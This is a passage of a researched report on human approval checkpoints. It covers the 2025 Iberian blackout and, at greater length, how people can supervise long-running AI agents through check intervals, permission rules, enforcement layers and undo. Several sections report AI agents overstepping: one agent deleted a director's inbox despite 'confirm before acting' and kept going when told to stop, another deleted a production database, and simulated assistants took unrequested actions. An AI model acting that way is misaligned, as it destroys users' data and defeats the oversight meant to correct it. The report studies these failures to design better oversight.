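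Every descent contained a conflict, so rarity can't explain why the pilots missed them. The pilots also had a professional stake in the skill being tested, although the simulator posed no physical danger. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures partly to poor feedback from the displays and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of the automation. The experiment suggests that a confirmation box should list everything that will change, including changes nobody asked for, which a permission prompt showing only `python3 setup.py` does not do.

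### The Iberian blackout

Power grid operators also have to anticipate side effects, and sometimes have only seconds to deal with them. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a 49-member expert panel, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including manual switching.

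The main problem was high voltage. In an alternating-current grid, reactive power, measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), flows back and forth without doing useful work. Long, lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth between regions. Operators cut exports to France and reconnected lines within Spain. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) notes that connecting 11 lines helped to calm the swings but raised voltages that were already high. Both measures left lines more lightly loaded. The panel judged that they had calmed the swings, and voltages remained within the permitted range afterward.

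The next rise began at 12:32. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, show what happened when such plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. At a power factor of 0.98:

change in reactive power = 500 × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 100 MVAr

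So the grid lost about 100 MVAr of absorption just as its voltage was rising. The disconnections then came quickly:

| Time | Event | Seconds since first large trip |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | More plants trip, 928 MW | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose step with the European grid | 22 |
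| 12:33:21 | Last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 24 |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout | 32 |

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage on the rest of the grid, and each further trip raised it again. Just before the first trip, the 400-kilovolt grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts. pv magazine reports that voltages then climbed past 435 kilovolts. If that happened by the time Spain lost synchronism with the European grid, the rise was at least 17 kilovolts in 22 seconds, though the two readings may come from different places.

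### Would faster switching have helped?

Operators switched Spain's shunt reactors by hand. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier because the swings were pulling the voltage down.

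Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts continuously, such as a generator's own voltage control, could have limited the voltage rise in that time. This weakens the case that automatic reactors alone would have saved the grid. They might have helped in the minute before, but that depends largely on the voltage at which they switch on. A switch set to 420 kilovolts would not have acted near Granada before the first trip, because the voltage there was still 417.9 kilovolts.

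The panel gives other causes at least as much weight. Several conventional power stations did not control voltage as Spanish rules required, and the fixed power factor plants did not respond to voltage changes. Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts, the same level above which some generators were allowed to disconnect. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that even much more inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning machinery on the grid's frequency) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

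The panel recommended a move toward automatic switching, but accounts differ on how firmly. According to Power Magazine, it said grid operators should implement automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a milder recommendation to analyze such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. Either way, the recommendation is voluntary. Red Eléctrica told Enlit that it "did not fail" and that Spain was already carrying out many of the panel's proposals.

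*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, is more critical of manual control. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Spread evenly over four hours, 100 actions would be one every 2.4 minutes. Software that checks the grid for hidden dangers typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes, so a 10-minute check would have come after about four actions, too late to warn about the first three. The operators could easily have approved each step using out-of-date information about the grid.

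Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, which drew on the panel's earlier factual report. Both own power stations, so they have an interest in shifting attention from generators to the grid operator. Still, the review's examples from abroad are useful. France switches about half of its equipment of this kind automatically. When a fault in Sweden lasted seven seconds in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, faster than any control room could have approved each action, and helped to prevent a collapse.

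Operators had more time earlier in the morning, when they could have brought in extra power stations. In recorded calls that Endesa gave to EPRI, they discussed a shortage of voltage control in the south and cited the market's preference for cheaper plants as an obstacle. The recordings don't show whether they thought they had the authority to depart from it. If they did not, they were working under an approval checkpoint for costly emergency measures that nobody had designed, and a clear rule on who may start an expensive plant would help more than a faster switch.

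### When the automatic action is wrong

Much of the damage on 28 April came from automatic trips, which needed no human approval. A power plant disconnects itself at high voltage to protect its equipment. According to Digital Substation, at least ten of the trips did not comply with the rules. Some plants had set their voltage limits too low, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Some measured the voltage in the wrong place, on their own side of a transformer, where it could be high while the main grid was still within limits.

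Each trip may have protected one plant, but together they helped to black out two countries. Having a person approve each trip would not have helped, because hundreds of megawatts disconnected within a second and a plant whose voltage really is dangerous must disconnect immediately. The panel recommends that grid operators verify the settings of the relays (the devices that trigger the trips) in advance, when an engineer can spend a day on a decision that a relay will carry out in a fraction of a second.

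Small changes to those settings can greatly affect how many plants trip. In a simulation of the British grid by Albustami and Taha, a drop in one plant's output caused 17 other plants to trip when their relays waited 0.05 seconds, but only 6 when the relays waited 0.2 seconds. When the plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, only one tripped. The longer wait had little effect in the other grids they simulated, so engineers would have to test each grid separately.

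The last automatic defense also failed, even though it worked as designed. When grid frequency falls, the system disconnects customers in stages to bring demand back in line with supply. It did so on 28 April, but voltage was already high, and EPRI warns that disconnecting customers in that condition tends to raise it further. Engineers had designed the scheme for a shortage of power. The panel now wants such defense plans to respond to fast changes in voltage as well.

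## When a long agent task should stop for a person

A grid operator may have only seconds to approve an action, whereas someone supervising an AI agent usually has time to consider any one action but faces far too many to consider them all. The evaluator METR measures the task length, in a skilled person's working time, at which an agent fails half the time. This 50% time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

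### A thousand prompts in one task

The 27 hours describe how hard the task is, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that needed nine hours for a 27-hour task and took one action every 30 seconds would take 1,080 actions. Approving each one in 10 seconds would take three hours, spread over the whole run, so the person could never leave the desk without stopping the agent. After 50 prompts, testers in Anthropic's 1,053-person study refused only about 5% of dangerous commands, and 1,030 of the prompts in this run would come after that point.

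The exact horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The latest horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Even at 12 hours, the agent in the example would take about 470 actions.

Agents do less well on ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks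 for the software that runs finished models. A company that stops its agents equally often in both kinds of work is probably checking one too much or the other too little.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots faced a similar problem when they wanted one operator to control several machines. They estimate the number with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = time an agent works alone / time it needs from a person + 1

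If an agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs a person for 3, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can handle, is 27/3 + 1 = 10. The person attends to each agent in turn while the other nine work. The 1 in the formula counts the agent receiving attention.

This assumes that the agents take turns perfectly. The table shows what happens if the times vary randomly around the same averages. The last column gives the number of agents that would produce the same output if they never had to queue.

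| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait per request | Output, in agents that never queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1.6 minutes | 4.8 |
| 10 | 83% | 6 minutes | 8.3 |
| 15 | 98% | 16 minutes | 9.8 |

Increasing the number of agents by 50%, from 10 to 15, raises output by only 18%. Unlike in the model at the start of the report, the queue can't grow without limit, because an agent sends no new requests while it waits.

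The time an agent needs from a person also includes the time it takes to remember what that agent was doing. If this takes a minute, the 3 minutes become 4 and the fan-out falls from 10 to less than 8. Longer tasks make the problem worse. An agent that works alone for nine hours has a fan-out of 19 if its work takes half an hour to review, but only 4 if the review takes three hours. Letting agents work alone for longer therefore allows one person to supervise more of them only if review time grows more slowly than working time.

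OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers often run coding agents in several sessions at once. The company's research organization runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not output. It also doesn't measure how many agents run at once, because agents can work at night. The 3.1 workdays come to about 25 hours, which could be three agents during office hours or one agent around the clock.

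### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

A person who can't approve every action could check the work at intervals. Checking too often wastes the person's time, but the agent can build hours of work on a mistake if the checks are too far apart. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for finding the best intervals.

One study began with eight people using three commercial agents on tasks such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same four steps. They checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the agent's actions from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then explained the mistake to the agent and waited while it redid everything from that point. In one case, the agent listed clicking July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9.

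The model gives each step a chance of success and assumes that one mistake spoils everything after it. It then calculates the expected time for each possible set of checks and picks the fastest. It leaves out the time to explain corrections, because the user has to explain each one wherever the checks are placed.

A task with two steps shows how this works. Suppose that confirming takes 5 seconds, inspecting one step during diagnosis takes 5, and redoing one step takes 10. Each step succeeds 90% of the time. If the user checks after each step, the expected time for one step, S, is:

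S = 5 + 0.1 × (5 + 10 + S) = 7.2 seconds

The user spends 5 seconds confirming each step. When a step is wrong, which happens one time in ten, the user also inspects it, waits for the agent to redo it, and confirms again. Two steps take 14.4 seconds on average.

With a single check at the end, the expected time, T, is:

T = 5 + 0.1 × (5 + 20 + T) + 0.09 × (10 + 10 + 7.2) = 11.1 seconds

There is a 10% chance that the first step is wrong, in which case the user finds the mistake at once but the agent has to redo both steps. There is a 9% chance that only the second step is wrong, in which case the user inspects two steps but the agent redoes only one. The single check is faster because both steps are right in the other 81% of cases, which saves the user a confirmation.

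If each step succeeds only half the time, the single check takes 57.5 seconds and two checks take 50. Both take the same time at a success rate of about 73%.

These results depend heavily on whether the user waits during the redo, because the model counts the agent's redo time as the user's time. If the user does other work meanwhile and the redo takes none of their time, the single check takes less of the user's time than two checks even at a 50% success rate (27.5 seconds versus 30). If each step takes the agent ten minutes and the user has to wait, two checks take less time even at a 90% success rate (146 seconds versus 208).

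### From two steps to a thousand

When errors are rare, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer for long tasks. A longer interval between checks saves confirmations, but leaves more steps to inspect and redo after a mistake, about half of the interval on average. The total time is lowest at:

steps between checks ≈ √(2 × time to confirm / (error rate × (time to inspect a step + time to redo it)))

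The best interval between checks grows with the square root of the average time between mistakes, so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes should work only about three times as long between checks. People may not expect this and may let it work ten times as long.

Suppose that half of all runs like the nine-hour run of 1,080 actions fail, and that mistakes occur at random. Each action then has a 0.064% chance of starting a failure. If confirming takes a minute, inspecting an action takes 5 seconds and redoing it takes 30 seconds, the person should check about every 73 actions, or every 37 minutes. If the person does other work during the redo, the interval grows to about an hour and a half.

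An agent's failures are probably concentrated in certain tasks rather than spread at random. METR found that on tasks near the limit of GPT-5, an older model, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent can't do a task, repeating a step won't help unless the person's correction supplies what was missing. A check soon after the start, when the person can abandon the attempt before much work is wasted, may therefore be more useful than several evenly spaced ones.

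### Forty-eight people and a simulated agent

Zhou and colleagues tested their model on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model put them and once with a single check at the end.

Tasks with intermediate checks took 229 seconds on average instead of 265, or 13.54% less time. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single one. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they only had to consider the latest steps.

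Nearly all of the benefit of intermediate checks came when the agent made a mistake early. The checks reduced the time taken by about 29% in those cases and by 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

Six of the seven tasks that each person supervised contained a mistake, so the experiment favored checking. On a flawless task, extra checks can only add time. The simulated agent's settings also came from older agents. At a success rate of 93% per step, it would complete a 16-step task without a mistake only 31% of the time. Current agents are more reliable on tasks like these, which would lower the model's recommended number of checks.

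More seriously, the model assumes users notice every mistake they check for. In the earlier sessions with eight people, participants missed a mistake in 5 of 40 trials. Missing one at an intermediate check may be worse than having no check, because the model then marks the earlier steps as correct, so the user looks for the cause only among the later ones.

Another assumption in the model is that the agent can redo any step. But nobody can take back an e-mail sent to the wrong person, and the harm it does has little to do with how long it takes to write a new one. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

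They also propose that the software update its estimate of an agent's success rate as the agent works. Suppose the estimate starts at 90%, weighted as if there had already been 9 successes and 1 failure. After 40 more successes it rises to 49/50, or 98%, and the checks become less frequent, much as Utah reduces physicians' review of AI prescriptions in stages. But the software counts a failure only if the user reports one. If a user approved everything without looking, the software would record no failures and ask even less often.

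### Rules set in advance

Users can decide in advance what the agent may do, instead of deciding when to check. In August 2026, Yan compared this approach with two other designs in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included answering e-mail and getting to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of them. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were overreach, meaning the user had not asked for them.

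One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the 10 actions that an AI model had flagged as needing a decision. A third wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Every action approved | Model picks what to ask | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
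| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules were the worst protected. They saw fewer prompts, but the difference in total time between them and the first group could easily be due to chance. The saving would grow over a longer period, because people write the rules only once.

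The main reason was that people avoided deciding. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and only 16 to "never". The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and people approved 133 of them. Another 15 overreach actions ran because a rule allowed them. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action and no required ones, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known that, and keeping the choice open probably seemed cautious.

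Participants also did not always stick to what they had said beforehand. Before the simulated day, they had said that the assistant should never do certain things. "Ask" rules later produced prompts about those things in 56 cases, and participants approved 24 of them. Standing rules help most when they completely block what a person firmly opposes, but these participants seldom used them that way.

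It is less clear why this group approved more of the prompts than the others did, 67% against 40% among people asked to approve every action. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, or the "never" rules may have removed the prompts people would have refused. The second explanation can't be the whole one, since 60% of all overreach actions went ahead in this group, counting those that the rules settled without a prompt.

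Yan did not assign everyone at random. After the first 100 submissions, all new recruits went into the standing-rules group, and they make up 19 of its 35 members. Among the 94 usable participants from the first stage, standing rules still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving every action. But only 16 of those 94 were in the standing-rules group, and a group that small would be very unlikely if the software gave each group an equal chance. Some people may have quit when they had to write rules, and those who stayed might have been more easygoing than the rest.

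The second group's result is discouraging for designs that rely on a model to direct people's attention. The model picked out all 7 overreach actions and only 3 of the 11 required ones, so 70% of the actions people saw were overreach, up from 39%. The filter saved time, but people still let nearly half of the overreach through, and they blocked no more of it than people who had to review every action. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this by having the classifier block the action instead of asking.

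### Why these people caught more than the coding testers

People asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of those that overstepped, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that the coding testers refused. The most obvious difference is that unwanted actions were more common, at 7 of 18, whereas each coding tester saw one dangerous command in a session. People miss more targets when targets are rare.

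The prompts were also easier to understand than shell commands because they described each action in ordinary words, including the recipient, the amount of money or the data involved. The sessions were also short, with at most 18 prompts, although the catch rate was only about 17% even for the coding testers' early prompts.

The two percentages also measure different things. The coding testers approved plainly dangerous commands, while Yan counted as overreach anything the user had not requested, even if it was useful. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. It also refused about 6% of the required actions.

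The comparison therefore doesn't show that ordinary users are more careful than programmers. Repeating Yan's experiment with one unwanted action among 200 would show how much of the gap comes from the rarity of unwanted actions, but nobody has done that yet.

### "Confirm before acting"

All three of Yan's designs enforced the user's decision, so a refused action did not run. Many people instead write their limits into the agent's instructions. Yan, citing Fast Company, reports that Meta's AI safety director told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the director's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

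The instruction looked like an approval checkpoint, but it could not block the deletions while waiting for an answer. In Claude Code's manual mode, a program separate from the language model stops the command. Here, the only safeguard was the expectation that the model would remember the request, recognize that it covered each deletion, and comply. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the instruction files that many programmers write for coding agents, where the model that might make the mistake also interprets the rule.

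Instructions to ask a person first are less reliable in long tasks. An agent that runs for hours often has to summarize earlier messages to make room for new ones, and the summary may leave out the instruction. An order to stop can also fail, because it may be in a message the agent has not yet read.

A user who wants a real limit has to put it somewhere the agent can't reinterpret it. The simplest way is to give the agent an account that can read e-mail but not delete it. Yan built a more flexible version, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It checks each call against the user's rules and then forwards it, blocks it or prompts the user. It could also allow ten deletions and then stop for a person.

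It takes a minute to test whether the software enforces a limit. The user can create a worthless message, tell the agent to delete it without asking, and see whether the software still stops the agent.

### Approving the plan

A person who approves a plan makes one decision before the agent starts, instead of many during the run. The results on early mistakes suggest that this is a good time for a review. Zhou and colleagues argue that early errors often come from a poorly communicated goal, which a written plan can expose before the agent does any work. However, their experiment didn't test plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, but that rate doesn't measure how many harmful plans they catch.

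Reading a plan can still be worth the time because, by a rough estimate, a failed nine-hour run wastes about $900. In a follow-up to its September report, OpenAI put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. Dividing that by the 25 hours of agent time per human workday gives about $100 an hour. This is only an order-of-magnitude figure, because the $2,400 is a median and the 25 hours is an average from two months earlier.

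Suppose that half of the runs fail and that a misunderstood goal causes a fifth of the failures. Having a person read the plan for five minutes, at $100 an hour, costs about $8 per run. If that person notices half of the misunderstandings, the average saving is $45 per run. If the agent costs only $6 an hour, as in the example at the start of the report, the saving falls to $2.70, and reading the plan is worthwhile only if the time lost to failed runs also matters.

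A plan can't cover everything. Wang and colleagues observe that a user can't list every permission in advance, because agents discover new sub-goals as they work and the world changes around them. A user who approves a plan to "move the old files to the archive" can't tell from it that the archive is full and that the agent will delete something to make room. An approved plan is also only an instruction unless software compares the agent's actions with it. A company could have software enforce the parts of the plan it can check, letting the agent act freely within the named servers, folders and budget and stopping it when it tries to go beyond them.

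### Stopping before irreversible actions

Checking with a person before each irreversible action covers decisions that the plan leaves open. Anthropic roughly estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. At that rate, the run of 1,080 actions would stop about 9 times. At a minute each, these stops would cost $15 of a person's time, compared with $300 for reviewing every action for 10 seconds.

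*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules block the worst actions and allow the safest, and a person decides on the rest. Huang and Zhou didn't measure how well such a gate works, but they warn that its effectiveness depends on how well it sorts actions.

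Yan tested how accurately a language model could label 120 tools by what they can do, such as deleting, sending or spending, using only their names and descriptions. When Yan used the labels to simulate rules that each blocked one kind of action, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. These error rates may be lower in ordinary use, because Yan deliberately included many difficult tools, but the test did not include misleading descriptions written to fool the model, as an attacker might write.

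If the sorting identifies 86% of the irreversible actions and the person refuses 60% of the harmful ones, the check stops about 51% of them. Nine one-minute stops then pay for themselves if unchecked runs would cause a $100,000 loss about once in 3,400 runs. At the coding testers' catch rate of 13.6%, the loss would have to happen once in 780 runs. Even that loss rate could be a reasonable assumption for an agent with access to a live database.

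Where the agent works matters as much as what it does. Wang and colleagues mention a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a development task, because its settings gave it write access to live systems. A check before the deletion might have helped, but the agent didn't need that access. Small, reversible changes can also add up to something nobody can undo in practice, for example if an agent renames ten thousand files and keeps no list of the old names.

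### Agents that ask when they are unsure

An agent that asks for help whenever it is unsure would not need to stop at fixed intervals or rely on a list of dangerous actions. It would still have to ask some questions, because users leave out details that no model could infer. A user who writes "Clean up my inbox", for example, hasn't said whether old receipts matter. Wang and colleagues cite research in which letting agents ask clarifying questions raised their task success by up to 74%. That was the largest reported improvement, and the tasks were missing important details, so the benefit is probably much smaller for a well-described task.

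An agent should ask when:

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If a wrong guess would waste $100 of work and a question costs the $2.23 from the example at the start of the report, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is more than about 2%. This rule works only if the agent estimates that chance accurately. An agent that estimates the risk at 1% when it is 5% will go ahead, at an expected cost of $5.

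Yan's labeling test gives limited evidence of how well a model's reported confidence identifies the cases a person should check. The model's labels differed from those of human reviewers on the main effect of 12 of the 120 tools. It reported low confidence for only 3 tools in total, so sending low-confidence cases to the user would have covered at most a quarter of its mistakes. Sending those cases to the user reduced the dangerous misses from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that were stopped or queried from 4% to 7%.

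Over ten attempts at the same task, the model changed its action labels for 5 of 10 difficult tools and none of 10 clear ones. Running the model several times and asking the user when the answers differ might therefore catch mistakes that its stated confidence does not reveal. It would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

The model that chose which actions to ask about in the simulated day did much better, picking out all 7 unwanted ones. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as about 65%. It was also judging requests from a separate, scripted assistant. An agent judging its own work starts from the same misunderstanding that caused the mistake, so it has less reason to be unsure.

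The agents that Zhou and colleagues reviewed mostly stopped only when they could not continue, for instance because they lacked a password. An agent that has misread the goal can usually continue, so stops of this kind would rarely catch that mistake.

The agent should also collect its questions before it starts, and work on something else while it waits for answers to any that come up later. In the fan-out example, an agent with other work to do loses no time to the queue.

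### Undo

When actions can be undone, a person can skip most checks and deal only with the actions that went wrong. The YoloFS experiment showed that this can work for files. Undo also helps with mistakes a person would have missed beforehand, since people can often see that a result is wrong even if they couldn't have spotted the command that would cause it.

People can restore a file only if they notice the damage while the old version still exists. If they take two days on average to discover a loss, and the time varies at random, a service that keeps deleted files for one day would save only 39% of them, while one that keeps them for a week would save 97%. A ten-second "undo" button is useless after a nine-hour overnight run. Extra storage usually costs less than a person's time, so a longer recovery period is one of the least expensive safeguards for a long task. The agent must not be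 able to delete the backups, or one mistake could destroy both copies.

For actions that a user can reverse or cancel, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can stop the action before it runs. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, and it suits a user who is watching. If the agent works overnight, the countdown has to last until the user returns. For example, an email program could hold the agent's outgoing messages until 9 a.m. The delay would hardly matter for a routine reply, but an answer that someone needs by 8 would arrive too late.
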